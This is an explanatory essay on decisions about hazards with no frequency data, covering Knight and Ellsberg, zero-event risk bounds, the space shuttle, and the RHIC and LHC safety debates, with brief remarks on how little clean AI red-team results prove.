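# Making decisions about hazards that have no precedent and no frequency data

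## What it means for a hazard to have no record

An unprecedented hazard is a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Most safety decisions can draw on frequency data, a count of how often an event happened in a known number of comparable trials or years. Insurers use such data to price fire cover. But some decisions come before any such count can exist. Regulators licensed nuclear power stations before any of the major reactor accidents. Biologists began to splice genes between species before anyone knew whether the new organisms could spread disease, and physicists switched on particle colliders that a few critics feared could destroy the planet. Governments now face the same difficulty with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because some of the harms researchers fear most from it have never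 happened.

In each case somebody with authority, such as a regulator, a funder or the head of a laboratory, has to permit, restrict or forbid the activity. Postponing the decision doesn't avoid the choice, because the activity either continues or stops in the meantime. Wrongly permitting the activity can lead to a catastrophe that everyone sees and nobody can undo, while wrongly banning it gives up its benefits, usually without anyone finding out that the danger wasn't real.

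### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" covers any chance of harm. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight kept the word for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience, as with house fires. He called the remaining cases "uncertainty" and thought people generally cannot form a group of instances for them because each situation is too nearly unique. An analyst assessing a first-of-its-kind reactor, for example, could class it with boilers, chemical plants or new inventions in general, and each class would suggest a different accident rate.

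In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) called matters uncertain when he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability. His examples included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and life expectancy was only slightly so. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. War came in 1939, but that does not establish what the right odds were in February 1937.

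Later writers widened Knight's category to deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, add doubt about which theory of rational choice to apply, and people who argue over unprecedented hazards do disagree about that. The most extreme case is one in which nobody can even list the possible outcomes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls ignorance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) puts many frontier AI risks in this category because analysts have neither observed them nor thought of them.

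Knight believed that the distinction made no difference to conduct when only one case was at stake. Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason to doubt this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random.

When people are offered a choice between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, many take red. When the choice is between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, many of the same people take black or yellow. Let R, B and Y be the probabilities of the three colours. The first choice makes sense only if R is greater than B. The second makes sense only if R + Y is less than B + Y, which means that R is less than B, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

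The pattern is easy to understand, because each time people choose the bet whose odds they know (exactly one third for red, two thirds for black or yellow). The odds of the bets they reject could be better or worse. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what puts people off, and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information behind a probability.

His evidence was informal, gathered by asking colleagues and acquaintances rather than by running a controlled experiment. Some of them, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the standard axioms or said that they would. But others wanted to stand by their choices even after reflection, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice those choices violate. This matters in practice for unprecedented hazards. If one official writes down "one in a thousand"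 based on a million trials and another writes down the same figure as a guess, many sensible people will want to treat the two figures differently. Whether they should is disputed, and defenders of the axioms regard the urn choices as plain mistakes.

### What a clean record shows

Once an activity is under way, its accident-free trials are evidence of safety, though people cite them as proof. The strength of this evidence can be calculated. If every trial has the same unknown accident probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n accident-free trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is less than 5% when n × ln(1 − p) < ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the condition becomes approximately p > 3/n. A run of n accident-free trials is therefore evidence against any accident probability above about 3/n, but it does not rule out lower ones.

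*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons reporting n operations with no deaths use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the death rate, for n above 30. By this formula, a thousand safe trials leave an upper bound of 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3% and people repeated the activity another thousand times, they would have a 95% chance of at least one accident. With no trials, the probability of seeing no accidents is (1 − p)^0 = 1 for any accident rate p, so the record rules out no value of p.

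When an event has not occurred in n cases, its probability is argued to lie below 3/n. People often mistake this upper bound for an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson give an example in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Nationally, 1% of sepsis cases end in an avoidable death. A hospital changes its procedure and sees no such death among 50 patients. The bound is 6%, so the new procedure could look much worse than the national rate, but their own best estimate, 2/(5n), is 0.8%, slightly below that rate.

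*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst should combine the clean record with everything else known about the case, since a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision calculation. Standard priors intended to assume nothing give different answers. After a thousand trials without an event, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of about 0.1% for the event's probability, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.05%. Before the first trial, the estimate is whatever the analyst assumed, so its justification depends entirely on the reasons for that assumption.

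The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the bound is 0.57%. But test-writers often create many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, the 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. And if the harm arises only in circumstances that the test left out, the clean result places no limit on it.

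A record of failed tests gives less assurance if an AI agent can keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages and ten failed test runs at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, that record is enough to certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 single-stage attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts.

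The American space shuttle shows how little a short run without accidents can establish about risk. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Solving the equation exactly for 24 flights gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of a loss per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at around 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The flight record was consistent with both estimates. To support the managers' figure from flight data alone, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

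NASA recalculated the early risk with thirty years of hindsight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) concluded that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. A collectSPACE news report gives NASA's retrospective odds as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. These figures come from a model, so they have their own error. If they are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 7%, which makes the run lucky but not extraordinary.

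### What can stand in for a count

Where there are few or no trials, analysts have used five kinds of substitute for frequency data. Physical theory is the most powerful when it applies. If a well-tested law forbids an event, trials are unnecessary. The remaining risk is argument failure, meaning that the safety argument is wrong in its theory, model or calculation. Another substitute is a natural analogue, a process in nature that has already done many times what the activity would do, without the feared harm. It provides something like a frequency count from a very large number of trials, as long as the natural process is similar in the respects that matter. Physicists relied on both theory and natural analogues in the collider dispute.

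When a whole plant has never failed, engineers often work from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves, which have plenty of records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this method to the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The analyst splits an accident into smaller events, gives each a probability and combines them. If each of two pumps fails once in every thousand times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. If a single flood can stop both pumps, their failures are not independent, and the analyst needs the probability of the flood instead.

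The method therefore depends on the analyst having thought of the flood. Jackson and colleagues argue that it suits frontier AI systems poorly, because they operate in open-ended settings where nobody can specify in advance how they might fail. Even for rockets, the method has underestimated risk. According to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), new launch vehicles failed in their early flights significantly more often than such assessments predicted. The assessments typically described a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience had removed many early faults.

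Near misses are a fourth source, and people can interpret them in opposite ways. On several shuttle flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. A count of near misses shows how often the first steps towards an accident occur, but one has to understand the mechanism to know how close those steps came to an accident.

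Without a record, estimates have to rely on expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends training experts in probability estimation, choosing panels with varied backgrounds, and using formal protocols such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. These measures reduce known biases, but they cannot give experts the feedback from real outcomes that teaches a weather forecaster when to say 30%. Feynman reported estimates of the probability that the space shuttle's main engines would fail, which were 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. Averaging these estimates would not explain why competent people differed by a factor of a thousand.

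### One table, three answers

Substitutes of this kind tend to leave a decision-maker with a wide range of probabilities, or with a single figure that few people trust. A decision-maker in that position has three main approaches to choose from. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action against serious harm before the harm is scientifically established. The expected value approach multiplies the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adds the results, and ranks the options by their totals. Robust decision making means choosing a plan that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, without settling on one set of probabilities.

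An invented case shows how they differ. A regulator can allow an activity, allow it with safeguards, or ban it. The units are arbitrary.

| Option | Hazard unreal | Hazard real |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −10,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | +70 | −2,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, a strict form of precaution, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −10,000, −2,000 and 0, so the regulator bans the activity. The rule needs no probabilities. It also takes no account of the upside, so the regulator would still ban the activity if proceeding could yield a million instead of a hundred.

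For expected value the regulator needs a probability that the hazard is real. Take 0.1%:

- Proceed: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 99.9 − 10 = 89.9
- Proceed with safeguards: 0.999 × 70 + 0.001 × (−2,000) = 69.9 − 2 = 67.9
- Ban: 0

The regulator lets the activity proceed without safeguards, which remains the best choice up to a probability of about 0.37%. Safeguards are the best choice from there to about 3.4%, and the ban is best above that.

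Suppose the experts agree only that the probability is between 0.01% and 3%. One simple robust rule uses regret, which here means how far an option's expected value falls short of the best option's at the same probability. Each option's regret is greatest at one end of the range, so we need to check only the two ends.

| Option | Expected value at 0.01% | Expected value at 3% | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 3% | Largest regret |
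|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 99.0 | −203.0 | 0 | 210.9 | 211 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 69.8 | 7.9 | 29.2 | 0 | 29 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 7.9 | 99 |

Safeguards have the smallest largest regret, 29 against 99 and 211, so the regulator requires them.

The payoffs are artificial, chosen so that the rules give different answers. At a probability of 5%, expected value would also favour the ban. The regret result depends on the range of probabilities. If the top of the range were 0.5%, the regulator would let the activity proceed without safeguards, and if it were 10%, the regulator would ban it. The result also depends on measuring regret across probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the older version, which compares outcomes state by state and uses no probabilities. The largest regrets are then 10,000 for proceeding, 2,000 for safeguards and 100 for the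 ban, so the regulator would choose the ban, as under maximin.

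## Particle colliders and the fear of destroying the planet

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world.

Emil Konopinski and colleagues, including Edward Teller, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They thought reactions in steam from the oceans were even less dangerous. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds their argument convincing but points out that they never gave a probability. They also admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed,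 and wanted more research because their argument had no satisfactory experimental basis.

A 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work. Bethe replied through a colleague that the analysis was definitive and did not support any statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and he thought it was far too large.

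As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected the interview. The figure of three in a million therefore probably shows how much risk he was willing to accept for everyone during a world war, but it is not evidence of how large the risk was. Some researchers now want AI companies to calculate a Compton-style figure for their own systems.

### Three collider scenarios

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together, which concentrates a large amount of energy in a tiny space. Public worry about them grew in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) traces the controversy to a letter in *Scientific American* from a reader who feared that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist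 Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might produce "strangelets", although he thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible either.

Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three of these dangers.

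One feared outcome was vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If the current state is not the most stable one, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of a more stable state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, far beyond the Earth.

A strangelet is a small lump of "strange matter", a hypothetical material that would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres across. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, a collider to be able to make them, and their stable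 form to be negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely. For example, nobody had found stable strange matter, and theory suggested that it would have a positive charge and so repel ordinary nuclei.

The remaining fear was that a collision would squeeze matter into a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be about 10^-22 times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form a black hole.

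### The cosmic-ray argument

Theory alone supported a good deal of this reassurance, but physicists also had a natural analogue. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them collide with more energy than any collider can produce. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this fact in 1983 to put a risk bound on vacuum decay, meaning a figure that the probability is argued to lie below. Their reasoning has four steps:

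1. Collisions like those in the collider have already happened in nature N times.
2. If each collision has a probability q of starting a catastrophe, the expected number of natural catastrophes is q × N.
3. No such catastrophe has happened, so q is probably not much larger than 1/N.
4. A collider that produces n collisions therefore has a probability of catastrophe below about n/N.

Hut and Rees counted about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached the Earth. Physicists expected about 2 × 10^11 collisions at RHIC in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a bound of 2 × 10^-36.

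The cosmic-ray argument works well for vacuum decay because a bubble would spread no matter how fast the particles that created it were moving. Speed does matter for strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving at high speed, so a strangelet might break up as it slowed down and a tiny black hole might pass straight through the Moon. In a collider, the momentum of the two colliding beams largely cancels, which could leave a dangerous product almost at rest. The Moon could therefore survive billions of years of cosmic rays even if a collider were dangerous.

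Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to close this gap. They considered collisions in space between two cosmic rays, which are rarer but would sometimes leave slow-moving products. Any stable strangelets among these products would eventually drift into star-forming gas clouds and later destroy the resulting stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

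The new argument also had gaps. Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that a strangelet might last more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Such a strangelet would decay in space before it reached a star, but could survive long enough on Earth to start a disaster. The Moon evidence also depended on treating iron as a good substitute for gold, because gold nuclei are so rare in cosmic rays and lunar rock that collisions between them give no useful bound.

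Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could invalidate both bounds. They replied that these assumptions would not make RHIC more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet, and that their case for safety rested mainly on theory. This is a fair reply, but relying mainly on theory loses much of the advantage of a natural analogue, which was to reassure people who did not want to rely on theory alone.

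A subtler problem is that observers can exist only where no catastrophe has happened. Suppose cosmic rays had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. People on the surviving planets would look back on billions of safe years, just as people on Earth do. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running.

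Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias by using the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would have been less likely to survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, which is evidence against a high rate. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10^-12 a year. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure depends on a model of when planets formed and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers. The bias matters most for vacuum decay, because a bubble travelling at the speed of light would kill observers before they could see it. Astronomers could survive the destruction of a distant star and record it, so the bias affects their observations of other stars less.

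### The bounds for RHIC

The two teams that studied strangelets at RHIC published several bounds, all for ten years of operation. The bounds differ depending on which natural collisions the teams treated as a good model.

| Team | Evidence and assumption | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-6 |
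| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energies | 1 × 10^-4 | 1 × 10^-5 |
| Dar and colleagues | Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^-8 | – |
| Dar and colleagues | Star brightness, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^-6 | – |

In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the original version, and he was not aware that Brookhaven had sought approval again.

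Kent later guessed that the mistake came from taking strong evidence against a near-certain disaster as strong evidence of safety. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^-10,000, or practically zero. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But it is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, because cosmic rays should then have produced only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon would have survived with probability e^-1, or 37%.

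Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the probability of catastrophe per run were as high as their bound of 2 × 10^-8, the expected number of catastrophes would be one.

Kent also converted the bounds into expected deaths. Multiplying the main bound of Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10^-8, by the world's population at the time, about six billion, gives 120 deaths. The weakest of the revised Moon bounds gives 60,000. These are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true probability were equal to it. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

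Multiplying in this way is a standard method of comparing risks, and anyone who thinks one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths occurring separately would want a stricter limit. But the calculation shows only whether the cosmic-ray bounds were enough on their own. Kent deliberately left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough.

### How small should the risk be?

Kent complained that the physicists had called the risk acceptable without comparing it with the limits used for other hazards. He took his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which gives 10^-6 × 5 = 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. An accident that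 kills six billion people gives the same expected deaths if its probability is 5 × 10^-6 ÷ (6 × 10^9), or roughly 10^-15 a year. He argued that the risk bound for a collider should be well below this.

He then considered future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there will be 10^17 lives. Counting them would tighten the standard to 10^-22 a year.

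Extending the rule for waste sites to the whole planet is open to question because it treats the rule as a limit on total deaths. If the rule instead limits the risk to each person, a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone would satisfy it, since each person would face that same risk. Kent would answer that society should be more averse to losing everyone at once, and many people would agree, but the figure of 10^-15 comes from that judgement as much as from the British rules.

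Critics also told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of research. He conceded that fundamental physics might one day save many lives, and that this could justify some risk, but said that supporters of RHIC had called the risk negligible rather than worthwhile. Others argued that an artificial risk hardly matters if it is much smaller than natural ones, such as the probability of perhaps 10^-9 to 10^-8 a year that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth. Kent replied that nobody could defend a factory that killed 10,000 people a year by saying that many more die of natural causes.

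### The changing safety case for the LHC

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches much higher energies than RHIC, and most of the worry about it concerned black holes. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers had called a collider powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Their calculation assumed that space has three dimensions, but in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that gravity could be much stronger at very short distances if space has extra, hidden dimensions. In that case the LHC, which was already under construction, might make a black hole every second.

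In 2003 a new CERN study group accepted that the LHC might produce black holes but said they would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest ones do so fastest. Most physicists accepted this, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit such radiation. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had misunderstood him and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

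In 2008 Steven Giddings, who had co-written one of the 2001 papers, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN published an argument meant to hold even if Hawking was wrong. Ord and colleagues describe it as having three layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

The first argument for safety is that any black holes made in a collider would evaporate, which Giddings and Mangano supported with reasons from several physical theories. If they did not evaporate, the second argument would rest on their electric charge. The Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so its survival shows that those are harmless. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge quickly without evaporating. This would be strange, because the process that removes the charge depends on physics very close to that of Hawking radiation, which causes evaporation.

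The last layer assumes that stable, neutral black holes exist. They would be so much smaller than atoms that they would pass through rock and rarely hit anything, so they would grow slowly. Their growth rate would depend on the number of dimensions. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano calculated that in a universe with seven dimensions, counting time as one, a black hole would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth. By then the expanding Sun would probably have swallowed the planet. With five dimensions, the minimum was only 300,000 years, which they considered too short to be reassuring.

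For these cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes. If dangerous black holes were possible, cosmic rays would have created some inside white dwarfs, and these black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago. Giddings and Mangano found eight known white dwarfs that were old enough and had a suitable mass and magnetic field. Johnson notes that the data on five of the eight came from a single paper.

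The official summaries sounded more confident than the original paper. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on their work, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the group's findings in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* and called the astronomical data "irrefutable". The committee also emphasised that cosmic ray collisions with the Earth had already equalled 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not trap every kind of black hole, which is why their argument also relied on white dwarfs.

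The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga soon published two objections. The first used a different model, in which a black hole could release energy quickly enough to resemble a continuous nuclear explosion. The second was that very small black holes, whose behaviour physicists cannot yet predict, might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano replied to the first within three weeks, saying that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently. When Johnson wrote in 2009, they had not replied to the second.

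Johnson sees a pattern in which physicists offered each argument with complete confidence and quietly dropped it when a weakness appeared. This is a good description of the 1999 claim, which lasted two years, but it is less fair to the later work. Johnson lists evaporation as abandoned, but Giddings and Mangano kept it as their first argument and added others in case it failed, so the case for safety was stronger in 2008 than in 2003. The changes show that physicists were too sure of particular arguments, not that the danger grew.

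### When the safety argument may be wrong

The history of the LHC raises the problem of argument failure, and Ord and colleagues have given it a simple mathematical form. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this leads to:

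P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine that the argument looks very solid, with a chance of only one in a thousand of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 0.000001001

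The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation in the report would hardly change the result.

Their estimate of how often arguments fail has some support. One statistical study suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but Dar and colleagues needed about thirty steps to reach their bound of 2 × 10^-8. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the bound.

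Experts have made serious mistakes even when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of four to eight megatons. It produced fifteen, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) recounts that one of the LHC's magnets burst during a test in 2007 because of an error in balancing simple forces, which four engineering reviews had missed. Kent's critique of the RHIC bounds also contained an error. He had accidentally doubled the worst bound, and he did not correct it until 2015, after Johnson had repeated the resulting figure of 1 in 5,000.

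The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues tried out some figures for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of a flaw multiplied by P(X|not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

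The figure could be much lower, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. If someone found an error in the white dwarf data, for instance, a disaster would still require extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking radiation and a way for black holes to lose their charge. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the reasoning about RHIC, but the risk they calculated after repairing it was still tiny. If P(X|not A) in the earlier example is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total is only about two in a billion. The total therefore depends on P(X|not A), which the formula does not help anyone to estimate.

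Independent safety arguments help, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. But the arguments that colliders are safe are not fully independent, so a single error could undermine more than one of them. Kent points out that the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the same theory that they are supposed to back up.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the formula might also seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can be completely certain that doing so will not destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. For colliders, physicists had described specific mechanisms for disaster that switching the machine off would prevent.

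This reply is sound for pencils, but it requires someone to decide first which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. The formula does not supply a plausibility threshold, meaning the minimum amount of evidence a harm scenario needs. Critics of the LHC would put strangelets and stable black holes above that threshold, while many particle physicists would consider them almost as implausible as the pencil scenario.

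Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the estimates in safety reports as stated. The estimate in their first example then becomes 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the figure in the report.

### Interested experts and the courts

Most of the people who judged these risks had a stake in the experiments. According to Johnson, three of the four Brookhaven reviewers planned to do research at RHIC. Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own. CERN called its 2003 group independent, although one of its six members was a CERN physicist. The 2008 safety group consisted of five physicists from CERN's theory division, including Mangano. CERN had already approved Giddings for a visiting position when he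 wrote the key paper, though he did not work there at the time. A five-member panel of the Scientific Policy Committee, which included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then reviewed the work for CERN's governing council.

John Ellis, a member of the 2008 group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson reads this as a sign that the researchers were working towards a fixed result. In the full quotation, Ellis said that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, and that the public had a right to see CERN demonstrate this. Either way, he did not expect a review to find a danger, and someone with that expectation is poorly suited to look for one.

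Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed their case because CERN has immunity there under a treaty. German courts refused to make the government use its CERN membership to block full-power operation, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in an email that gave no reasons.

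Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter to *Scientific American*, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii. The department had helped fund the LHC, and the two men argued that the government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American contribution was too small to give her court jurisdiction, although she wrote that the debate concerned more people than just physicists. When Johnson surveyed the cases in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

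He wanted courts to be able to decide such cases but did not think cost-benefit analysis would help them. If each of six billion lives is valued at $5 million, the loss of humanity comes to $30 quadrillion, or nearly $4 septillion with future generations included. Yet American law generally awards no damages for death itself, only for things like the losses of surviving relatives, so on that basis the sudden death of everyone would be valued at zero.

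Johnson proposed that judges should instead assess how likely the experts were to be wrong. They would ask how new and disputed the underlying theory was, and how many assumptions, calculations and observations the safety case depended on. They would also look for groupthink, self-deception and conflicts of interest among the scientists. Courts cannot settle particle physics questions, but they are used to questioning witnesses and making organisations hand over documents. They also had some precedent for stopping an activity before it had hurt anyone. In 1946 an American appeals court overturned a refusal to halt coal mining that threatened to cause landslides onto a railway. The experts disagreed, but the court said it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

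This proposal's weakness is that it would raise doubts about almost any experiment at the frontier of science, because the theory is usually new and most of the people who understand it want the experiment to go ahead. Johnson thought CERN did badly on his criteria, but he also thought the chance of a disaster was slim, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. His questions are more useful for judging when a safety case needs an outside check than for judging whether an experiment is dangerous. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested one such check for RHIC, in which a "blue team" assesses the danger objectively while a "red team" tries to prove that the experiment is unsafe. Kent supported this idea, as did Ord and colleagues.

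### What years of safe running add

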